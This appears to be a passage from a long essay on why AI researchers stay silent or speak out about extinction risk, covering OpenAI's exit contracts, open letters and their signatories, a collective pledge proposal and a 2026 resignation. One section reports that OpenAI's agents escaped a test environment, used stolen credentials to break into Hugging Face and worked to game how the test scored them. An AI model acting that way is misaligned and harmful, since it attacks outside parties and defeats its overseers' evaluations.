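The clearest evidence of a penalty for speaking comes from contracts. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Under the paperwork they signed on joining, employees who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity. A general release is usually just a waiver of legal claims, so hardly anyone gave this requirement much thought.

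The news site Vox revealed in May 2024 that the release departing employees were asked to sign included a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Merely acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose equity probably worth millions of dollars. Willison (2024) reproduces the central passage.

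The company also put leavers under time pressure. In two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing could affect their equity. When another refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and said instead that he wouldn't be eligible to sell it in future. OpenAI was private, so employees depended on sales it organised, and equity they couldn't sell was not worth much to them. Most leavers gave in to the pressure and signed.

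A former employee who had sold her right to complain wasn't allowed to say so, so neither outsiders nor other employees could tell her from one who was content. Each person who left quietly therefore made the company look a little more harmonious to those who stayed. Kuran thought hidden opposition props up a regime in the same way.

Altman apologised the day after Vox's first story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. His signature was on incorporation papers of April 2023 that gave the company the power to take equity back. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused him in an April 2025 court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration accompanied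 a brief by former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The dispute matters little for the question of silence, because a threat will keep people quiet if they believe it, even if nobody ever carries it out.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit paperwork. It promised to remove the non-disparagement language from that paperwork, and it released former staff from existing non-disparagement clauses unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Senior people can probably negotiate such mutual clauses more easily, so the exception may have covered some of those whose opinions would have carried most weight.

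*OpenAI Fallout*, a forum post from the time, expressed doubt that everyone had received the message and suggested that prominent safety researchers might have been left out. The writer had no direct evidence but pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so.

### Costs that don't fall

A contract affects a worried person differently from her colleagues' disapproval. Suppose that it adds a fixed cost, L, to the reputation that a researcher loses by voicing her worry. The condition for speaking becomes

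N(x) − N(1 − x) > f(1 − S) − F(S) + L.

With the same invented numbers as before, this reduces to S > 1 − x + L/8. A researcher with a private view of 0.9 and no contract speaks once she expects more than 10% of her colleagues to do so. If she would lose 4 units under a contract by speaking, the threshold rises to 60%. If she would lose 8, it rises to 110%, so she stays silent even when everyone else is speaking.

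An open letter or a brave colleague can change S but not L. If such terms bind many people at a company, a cascade could spread through universities without reaching that company. When the company then releases them from the terms, several may speak at once without having influenced one another, and an observer could easily mistake this for a cascade.

L is not entirely fixed, however. OpenAI dropped the terms six days after Vox published its first story, because former employees had passed on documents and many current employees were angry. A few people who took a legal risk removed a large cost for everyone else, whether or not anyone else had spoken about extinction. A company that could enforce a contract against one critic may also find it too embarrassing to pursue fifty.

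The agreements also can't explain all the silence about extinction. A former OpenAI employee who says that AI in general has a one in ten chance of killing everyone has not obviously criticised the company. She would take a greater risk if she added that OpenAI was making this more likely. A cautious person with millions at stake might avoid the whole subject, but the agreements don't explain why academics, or staff at companies that never used such terms, kept quiet.

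### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The risks they listed ranged from entrenched inequality to human extinction. They argued that the companies have information about these risks that the public doesn't, and that broad confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns with anyone but the companies.

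The signatories asked the companies for four commitments. The first was not to forbid criticism over risks or punish it by interfering with anyone's vested equity. The second was to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The third was to support a culture of open criticism, within limits that protect trade secrets. The fourth, and most radical, was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

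Seven people signed by name and six anonymously.

| Employer | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current staff | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former staff | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current staff | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former staff | 1 | 0 |

The six unnamed signatories endorsed the same text as the other seven, so a lack of concern can't explain why they withheld their names. All four current OpenAI employees did so, as did two of the seven former ones. This is some of the best evidence that employment changes what worried people will say under their own names, though the group is tiny and self-selected. The letter refers only to "various forms of retaliation", which doesn't make clear whether the six feared lawyers, managers or colleagues. The two former employees may have been concerned about new employers. Neel Nanda signed by name while working at Google DeepMind, so at least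 one current employee of a frontier lab felt able to.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group made few specific allegations. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, told reporters that OpenAI was racing recklessly, but his one concrete complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. The group may also have had nothing more to reveal.

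### What the law protects

The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because they focus on illegal activity. An engineer who reports that her company is falsifying its accounts can usually claim protection, but if she reports that it is training a system she thinks could escape human control, she may not be reporting anything illegal.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, when they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It gives no similar protection to someone who goes to a newspaper. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would protect AI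 workers nationwide, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

Laws like these make it safer to report a particular danger to an official. They do much less for a researcher who wants to say on a panel that she thinks AI may kill everyone. She has no incident to report, and she may fear that friends and reviewers will think less of her, which they are free to do.

### Softened messages

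Some worried people say they soften their views to get results. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked this practice in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had discussed a pause in AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and found that too many of these people reasoned the same way. These people thought that stopping progress towards AGI would be good but impossible, so they should argue for something feasible. They believed that admitting their more extreme view would make them lose credibility on the feasible proposals, so they should choose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour told readers who reason this way that they are hiding their beliefs.

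These people mainly hide a policy preference, not a judgment about risk. Their conduct is also a borderline case of preference falsification, because they fear for their reputations but value them as a means of influencing policy. Someone who loses credibility with officials may also lose invitations and a career, though, and she may not be sure which loss she minds more.

Leahy and Alfour were well known for wanting a halt, which makes their evidence harder to interpret. A policy adviser who tells them privately that a halt would be wonderful but is infeasible may be confiding in them, or may be politely declining to join their campaign. The graduate student in Kuran and Sunstein's example, who told each audience what it wanted to hear, would have said much the same.

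*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the essay, reports that some readers objected that leaving something out is not lying. One of them argued that witnesses wouldn't have to swear to tell "the whole truth" if omissions were already lies. The author was not persuaded. The objection seems right about ordinary English, but it doesn't help anyone trying to learn what a field believes. If a hundred advisers would each like development to stop but call only for better testing, officials will wrongly conclude that nobody serious wants it to stop, even though none of the advisers said anything false.

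Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more practical case for candour in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks listeners respond to how a speaker seems to feel about her concern, and take it less seriously if she sounds ashamed of it. If he is right, people who soften their message as a tactic have misjudged what works. The disagreement is partly empirical, and researchers could test that part by randomly assigning legislators' staff to hear a blunt or a softened version of the same briefing. Anecdotes about successful meetings can't settle it, because people tend to remember the meetings that went well.

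Researchers sometimes soften their public statements without hiding a firm opinion. Bengio asks both sides to avoid overconfident statements, and he recalls a disagreement between two physicists in 1939. Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance and thought the conservative thing was to play this down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A researcher who follows Fermi might put extinction at 10% and still sound relaxed in public, because she thinks scientists shouldn't advertise unlikely speculations. This is a professional norm about evidence, but it is hard to tell apart from a fear of looking silly, and colleagues may punish people who break the norm.

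Other researchers may have no settled view to hide. When Lazarus asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out billions of people, Hinton said he didn't want to give a number. Lazarus pressed him, and a minute later Hinton offered what he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal: if you have two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, you should say 50%. It seems more likely that he made up an estimate because a journalist wanted one than that he had been concealing a terrifying one.

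### Those who haven't spoken

These accounts come only from researchers who have since spoken up, so they can't be used to estimate how many others are still silent. There would be no accounts at all if the pressure had silenced everyone. If 30 researchers say they once hid a worry, they could be 30 out of 40 who did so or 30 out of 4,000.

The best-known witnesses are also unusual. Hinton was 75, Bengio was among the most eminent scientists in the field, and Hendrycks runs an organisation that exists to reduce the risks he talks about. They can say little about how a 27-year-old engineer whose visa depends on her job feels about the subject. She may be quiet because she is more afraid than they ever were, or because she has barely thought about extinction.

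If people like her speak later, their recollections will be hard to check. Historians can already reconstruct OpenAI's exit terms from signed and dated contracts, but people rarely document their fear of ridicule. The Right to Warn letter is a partial exception. If the four OpenAI employees who signed it anonymously ever give their names and can prove that they signed, the letter will show that they were concerned before such concern became respectable.

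## Open letters and statements as a way to make concern public

An open letter has a fixed text and date, whereas people who recall being worried years ago may misremember when their worry began. Between 2015 and 2026, AI researchers signed six prominent documents about AI and its risks. The organisers of two of them wrote that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many people shared a concern.

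| Document | What signatories endorsed | Who could sign | Names and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter, January 2015 | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Anyone | Public names |
| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | 23 principles, one of them on catastrophic and existential risks | Conference participants, then anyone | Public names |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Anyone | Public names; over 50,000 in under two months |
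| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | One sentence that makes reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | AI experts and public figures | Public names, confirmed by work email; about 350 at first |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Anyone | Public names; 32,214 soon after publication |
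| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development | Employees of frontier AI companies | 867 public names and 267 anonymous entries on the first day |

The signature totals are a poor measure of how many AI researchers are worried. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised four of the six documents and let anyone sign them. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute personally collected signatures from hundreds of researchers and people in industry before it published the pause letter. Most of the 50,000 signatures came later, from anyone who filled in the form. Three of the first ten people listed on the October 2025 statement are AI scientists (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell). The others include the entrepreneur Richard Branson and the political strategist Steve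 Bannon. Only company staff could sign Pacing the Frontier, but its signatories still include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The 2015 letter accompanied a conference in Puerto Rico. It called for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want them to do. It didn't mention extinction, so a researcher could sign it without admitting to any fear.

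Two years later the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, described it as a sequel to the first. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the second conference served partly to bring AI safety research into the open. The audience particularly liked a talk on how to end the taboo around it. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his interest from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly researching it too.

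If the story is accurate, it is a clear case of pluralistic ignorance. Both men hid an interest because of what they expected others to think, and at least one of them was wrong about the other. But the published account is third-hand and doesn't name them, and an interest in a research topic doesn't show that either man expected a catastrophe.

Alexander also describes how the organisers made it safe to attend. They scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in the middle of several days on unemployment and autonomous weapons, so anyone worried about looking foolish could tell friends they had come for the other sessions. Well-known researchers, including public sceptics, then heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and heard the audience applaud.

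He thought this did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued such research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". Strictly speaking, people can have common knowledge only of something true, but a worried postdoc decides whether to speak based on what he expects others to do. Applause can change that expectation even if half the people clapping are only being polite. Speakers also mentioned the lucrative grants they had won, so attendees could see a reward for working on safety as well as a lower penalty. A researcher who took up the subject afterwards may have felt freer to follow an old interest, or may have been attracted by the funding.

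The principles revealed little about what anyone believed. Alexander thought most of them were platitudes, although he heard that people at some tables argued over them fiercely while people at others rolled their eyes. The principle on catastrophic and existential risks calls for precautions in proportion to the expected impact, so someone who expected no impact could sign it sincerely.

### Why one sentence is easier to sign

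In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote in a preamble that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about some of AI's most severe risks. They hoped the statement would overcome this obstacle and "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

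The preamble therefore makes two of the three disputed claims: that people had kept quiet for reasons other than disbelief, and that a visible list of names would help. It gives no evidence for either, and doesn't specify whether the difficulty came from colleagues, employers or contracts. But the organisers designed the statement as if both claims were true.

The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism and asks for no particular policy. Any of these would have given somebody a reason not to sign. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers think extinction from AI deserves serious attention, 40 of those 80 favour a six-month pause, and 20 of those 40 think GPT-4 is the right place to stop. A bare statement of concern could get 80 signatures, while a letter with both details could get 20. The 60 who objected only to the details would look unconcerned, and anyone waiting for 30 colleagues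 to sign first would keep waiting.

Kuran's inequality also shows how milder wording changes who signs. Suppose that instead of choosing between denying the worry (position 0) and voicing it in full (position 1), a researcher with private view x can sign a statement at some position p in between, or else stay at 0. With the same invented numbers as before, and the same social rewards for signing, she signs when

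S > (1 − x + |p − x|) / 2,

where S is the share of colleagues she expects to sign and |p − x| is the distance between the wording and her view. If she expects three in ten to sign, she signs a statement at position 1 only if her private view is above 0.7. She signs one at 0.6 if her view is above 0.5. The milder statement collects more names and reveals less about each person behind them.

A milder statement is also a little less attractive to people who are very worried. A researcher with a view of 0.9 would sign the stronger statement once she expected more than 10% of her colleagues to sign it, but she would need to expect 20% for the milder one, because it understates her view. In practice, a mild statement probably attracts less ridicule, which would lower her threshold for signing it.

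The early signatories also mattered because they made signing safer for some employees. Of the first 50 names on the Center's page, 12 belonged to people at three leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and ten of those 12 were founders or executives. Employees of these labs who signed were agreeing with their bosses, which made signing an unusual form of dissent. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, was unlikely to embarrass her employer by signing a sentence that its chief executive had signed. Staff at Meta lacked this protection because Meta's leaders didn't sign.

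The organisers confirmed signatures through work email addresses and published only names they considered notable enough, which gave the list authority. But a doctoral student who saw that Hinton had signed would still know little about how people in her own department would react if she raised the subject. Not everyone on the list was a researcher either. The Center classed 29 of the first 50 names as AI scientists and the other 21, including Sam Altman, as "other notable figures".

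### What the signatures meant

Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, signed the May 2023 statement and was surprised by the headlines that followed. He explained on 1 June, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, all of which he thought should be taken seriously without panic, and he admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

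Schneier's earlier writing supports his account. In a 2018 book that he quotes in the post, he wrote that he was less worried about AI and saw fear of it more as a mirror of our own society, so he didn't invent his scepticism after signing to escape embarrassment. His signature overstated his private view, but he had misread the text and nothing suggests that anyone pressed him. Anyone who treats the list as a count of people who expect extinction will still include him.

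Schneier has a large readership and could correct the record within days. A little-known professor who had made the same mistake might not have bothered, so public corrections probably understate how often it happened. Schneier also agreed with three critics who guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a long way off, but neither he nor the critics had polled the signatories.

The best evidence on why people signed concerns the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly every early signatory from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signatories.

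Almost none of these signatories had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. As a group, they talked more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

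The letter's signatories wanted to draw attention to their concerns. Some hoped to get regulators to act, others to help the public understand the technology better, and others to give developers an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Baeza-Yates signed because he thought the names already on the letter made it likely to have an impact.

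Baeza-Yates signed after seeing who else had, because the other names made the letter more effective. From the outside this would look like a reputational cascade, but he doesn't mention whether the names made signing safer. Kuran's 1989 model leaves out this concern for effectiveness, which seems to have been the main motive among the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed.

A few signatories did have extinction in mind. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. A reader couldn't tell from the signatures alone that his reasons for signing differed from Vardi's.

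The study is a course paper that was not peer reviewed, and its small sample overrepresents MIT. The interviewees approved its portrayal of them. Its questionnaires covered why people had signed, but not whether they had held back before or feared what colleagues would think, so it may have missed people who were relieved to speak at last. It is still good evidence that many early signatories sounded more worried about extinction in public than they were in private, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been hiding their worry.

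Refusals to sign are also hard to interpret. The organisers of a separate statement in favour of banning superintelligence approached people who had done technical work on AI safety, mostly outside the frontier labs. Some agreed with the statement but declined to sign because they disliked an ambiguous term, thought policy was beyond their expertise, wanted to save political capital, or preferred not to put themselves forward. Only the last reason plausibly reflects fear for their reputations, and it could just as well reflect shyness.

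### A prohibition and a request for tools

The October 2025 superintelligence statement, like the May 2023 sentence, was meant to create common knowledge, in this case of how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence", according to the Future of Life Institute. Like the pause letter, it also made a policy demand, which was to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

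The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) signed the statement and described the argument it caused in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that any concrete version of the prohibition on building superintelligence would not feel nice to sign, because somebody would need the power to enforce it worldwide. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

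Ball added that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. He objected to the condition about proving safety because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have spoken out even without it.

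Nine months later, Ball, by then an OpenAI employee, signed Pacing the Frontier. This doesn't necessarily mean he had become more worried, because the two texts ask for different things. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the new statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The concern was that AI systems might start to design their successors faster than anyone could understand or control them. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

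A signature on Pacing the Frontier is weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is, and better evidence of how a statement's wording and a person's employer together affect who signs. The October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which several labs are openly trying to build, and none of its first ten signatories worked at a frontier lab. The first ten names on Pacing the Frontier, a much milder text, include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic. Jacob Coxon signed it by name in July, then resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about extinction.

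*Pacing the Frontier* allowed people to sign anonymously. A GitHub user copied the list of signatories on 28 July, the day it appeared (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (24%) had withheld their names. They endorsed the same cautious text as the named signatories, who included some of the most powerful people in the industry, so a difference in stated belief can't explain their choice to stay anonymous.

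Nearly half the signatories of the much more critical Right to Warn letter had withheld their names, but that letter had only 13 signatories. Some of the 267 may have withheld their names because they feared managers or colleagues, and others to keep strangers from contacting them or to avoid visa trouble. The share of anonymous signatures at least suggests that senior signatures hadn't made everyone comfortable, but it doesn't show how many employees found even an anonymous signature too risky.

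533 of the signatures, or 47%, came from Anthropic, compared with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, although Google and Meta are far larger companies. Concern may be more common at Anthropic, or signing may have been more acceptable there. We can't tell which from the list, because worried people may choose to work at a company that takes their worry seriously.

### Did the letters make anyone speak?

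To show that a document freed people to speak, one would need to find signatories who were already worried but had said nothing in public, and show that they spoke because others had. The most prominent signatories of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement had already spoken publicly, Bengio and Russell by signing the pause letter that March, and Hinton and Altman by talking about the dangers. If the statement freed anyone to speak, it was probably the less prominent signatories.

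Hinton doesn't fit the second test either. He looks like a better case for the pause letter because he spoke publicly about six weeks after it appeared, but by his own account he had recently changed his mind, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter.

In AI Impacts' anonymous surveys, opinion in the wider field hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, so the two 2023 documents don't seem to have persuaded many researchers that the danger was greater than they had thought. The documents may still have made worried researchers more willing to speak up, which the surveys didn't measure.

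The effects of events in 2026 were even harder to separate. One week before Pacing the Frontier appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as calling it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. This was close to what the letter's signatories wanted, but he gave the new capabilities as his reason. David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a nonprofit, told Nolan that many people's concern was probably a general unease that many things had contributed to.

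The timing of the signatures is a rough test of whether seeing so many names set off a cascade of others speaking out. There were 1,134 signatures by the end of the first day and more than 1,200 on the next. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 on 2 August, so about 86% of that total had signed by the end of the first day, and the following five days added 190. A cascade would probably have produced a larger rise after publication. The organisers seem to have done most of the persuading before the list was public.

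A cascade may still have happened privately, as colleagues told each other who had agreed to sign. Or nearly everyone willing to sign may have done so within hours, leaving few people for the list to influence. The organisers could tell which happened if they kept a record of when each person was invited, what the invitation revealed about earlier signatories, and when the person signed. People signing soon after a close colleague would be better evidence of a cascade than a total that rises with each news report.

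The list also repeats some names from 2023. At least four of its first ten signatories (John Schulman, Dario Amodei, Anca Dragan and Wojciech Zaremba) are among the 50 at the top of the Center for AI Safety's page, so they were not speaking out for the first time. Of the 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day, only 70 had added a public comment, so most contributed only a name or an anonymous entry.

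The clearest effects were on people outside the field. Within a week, US congressman Josh Gottheimer had cited the signatories in a call for mandatory rules on AI (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Like the writers of the headlines that surprised Schneier, he gave the signatures his own interpretation. Some signatories may have welcomed his support, but they had asked for the tools to pace development, and some of them might not support mandatory rules.

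A letter can also make it harder for others to voice concern later. Mowshowitz was glad when the pause letter appeared, although he thought it deeply flawed and didn't sign it. He now thinks that reaction was a mistake. In his view, the letter weakened the better May 2023 statement, and opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who warns about advanced AI, claiming that they must have wanted the pause. If he is right, a bold public statement can increase the risk to the reputations of people with milder views.

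He also suggests asking those who signed the May 2023 statement to reaffirm it, since he thinks many people's attitudes to the risk have worsened since then. A signature shows what someone was willing to endorse on the day they signed. Over the next two years, a signer may have become less worried, or her employer may have become less tolerant, but her name would still be on the list.

### Signing only if others do

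Three of the ten researchers in the earlier example could start a cascade by signing a letter together. Organisers can make signing safer by keeping names secret until enough people have signed. If too few do, only the organisers will know who signed.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, applies this idea to actions. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab made the same promise. The author left both numbers open. Researchers could keep the promise by taking a sabbatical, walking out or working only on safety. Part of the inspiration came from biologists who had agreed to stop working on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

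The plan would start with a survey asking lab employees which version of the pledge they would accept, if any, and what would stop them. If enough of them seemed willing, a website would collect pledges under real names and publish only a running total for each company, with the companies labelled A, B, C and so on. The public could then see how many people were ready to act, and those who had pledged would know when the trigger was close.

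Checking identities is the hardest practical problem. The website would have to confirm that a person works at a lab without alerting the lab, and the author sees no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. The Center for AI Safety could use work email in 2023 because its signatories expected their names to be public. A leak from this website would expose people before enough others had joined to protect them. The survey would probably also need approval from a university ethics board, which would ask how the organisers planned to protect the answers.

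Requiring every lab to take part gives each one a veto. The proposal lists seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the threshold N were 100 pledges per lab, and six labs had 500 each while the seventh had 99, the stoppage would not begin even though 3,099 people had pledged to join it. Employees at the Chinese labs may face government scrutiny as well as dismissal, so the threshold would be hardest to reach there. Leaving those labs out would make the trigger easier to reach but might deter American employees who fear giving China an advantage.

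Joining in large numbers also protects people from only some of the consequences. A company might hesitate to dismiss 500 researchers at once, but foreign staff on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and some employees can't afford several months without pay. Like the contract penalty L in the earlier example, these consequences don't lessen as more people join.

Even if the pledge worked as designed, a walkout might not achieve much. One commenter said that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, and estimated that less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders. The author accepted that the period when researchers could have a major effect might be ending. Two months later, the signatories of Pacing the Frontier worried that AI systems might take over the work of building their own successors, which would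 leave striking researchers with less work to withhold.

The totals would also need careful interpretation. When the total is far below N, pledging carries almost no risk, so people may make a pledge they would not keep. As the total approaches N, some may withdraw, and the pledges that remain are better evidence that people are willing to make a real sacrifice. The author suggests that a failed pledge would still be informative, because it would show that researchers were reluctant to act and so strengthen the case for government regulation. But a low total could also mean that worried people didn't trust the website with their names.

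## The September 2026 resignation and those who spoke after it

Six weeks after staff at the frontier labs asked the US government to help pace AI development, one of them resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within three days, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said similar things under their own names. Of all the episodes among AI researchers, this one looks most like a reputational cascade. It is also unusually easy to date, because each post is timestamped to the minute.

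### Before the resignation

Earlier departures that year had no such effect. In February, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with an open letter about a world in peril and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, but neither made extinction the main complaint. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract that he thought lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He then discussed extinction with Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, a podcast from August. ("P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

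In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test scored them and how to get around it.

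The break-in alarmed people at the labs. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees for a report that The Straits Times also ran, as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. Nine sources said that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast. So some worried researchers had apparently discussed their concerns with people at competing companies before Coxon resigned.

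Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X on 8 September, starting at 8:04 pm Eastern time. He was a 27-year-old mathematician who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He feared a system that could improve itself faster than anyone could supervise it, but he didn't think existing models could cause extinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level.

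Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he objected to what he thought the race would eventually make it do. He told the New York Times that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had added to his fears, but described his decision as mostly gradual and emotional until "it kind of snapped".

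### Who was new

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes after Coxon's thread appeared. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces several of the posts that followed. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote shortly after midnight that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but found the pace of development terrifying. Around noon on 9 September, Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. That afternoon Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of getting out alive.

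Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. The Peak's *the ai apocalypse warnings are getting louder* quotes Samuel Marks, a senior researcher at Anthropic, as saying AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad. On 11 September, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI "will kill us all".

Zeteo said nine people, including Coxon, had "come out of the woodwork" in the previous 72 hours. One of them, Turner, had given his 25% estimate on a podcast the month before. Several of the most prominent people who spoke that week had been on record for much longer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected some of their earlier estimates, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, called Paul Christiano a longstanding believer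 in the risk.

| Speaker | September 2026 | Already public |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | AI builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Signed Pacing the Frontier by name in July |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board on 9 September | Expects permanent loss of control if superintelligence arrives without better alignment | A 2016 paper on AI safety, written with Dario Amodei among others |
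| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (2025) |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | 25% (August 2026) |

That leaves Hubinger, Wolfe, Wang, Thomas, Steele, Marks and Kirsch as possible newcomers. Hubinger and Steele work on AI safety, so their concern can't have surprised their colleagues, even if Hubinger's figure was new to almost everyone who read it. Someone would have to search the others' old posts, talks and signatures to find out whether they were speaking for the first time. Until then, the number of people who said alarming things that week is only an upper limit on how many had been silent before.

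### What staff had been saying in private

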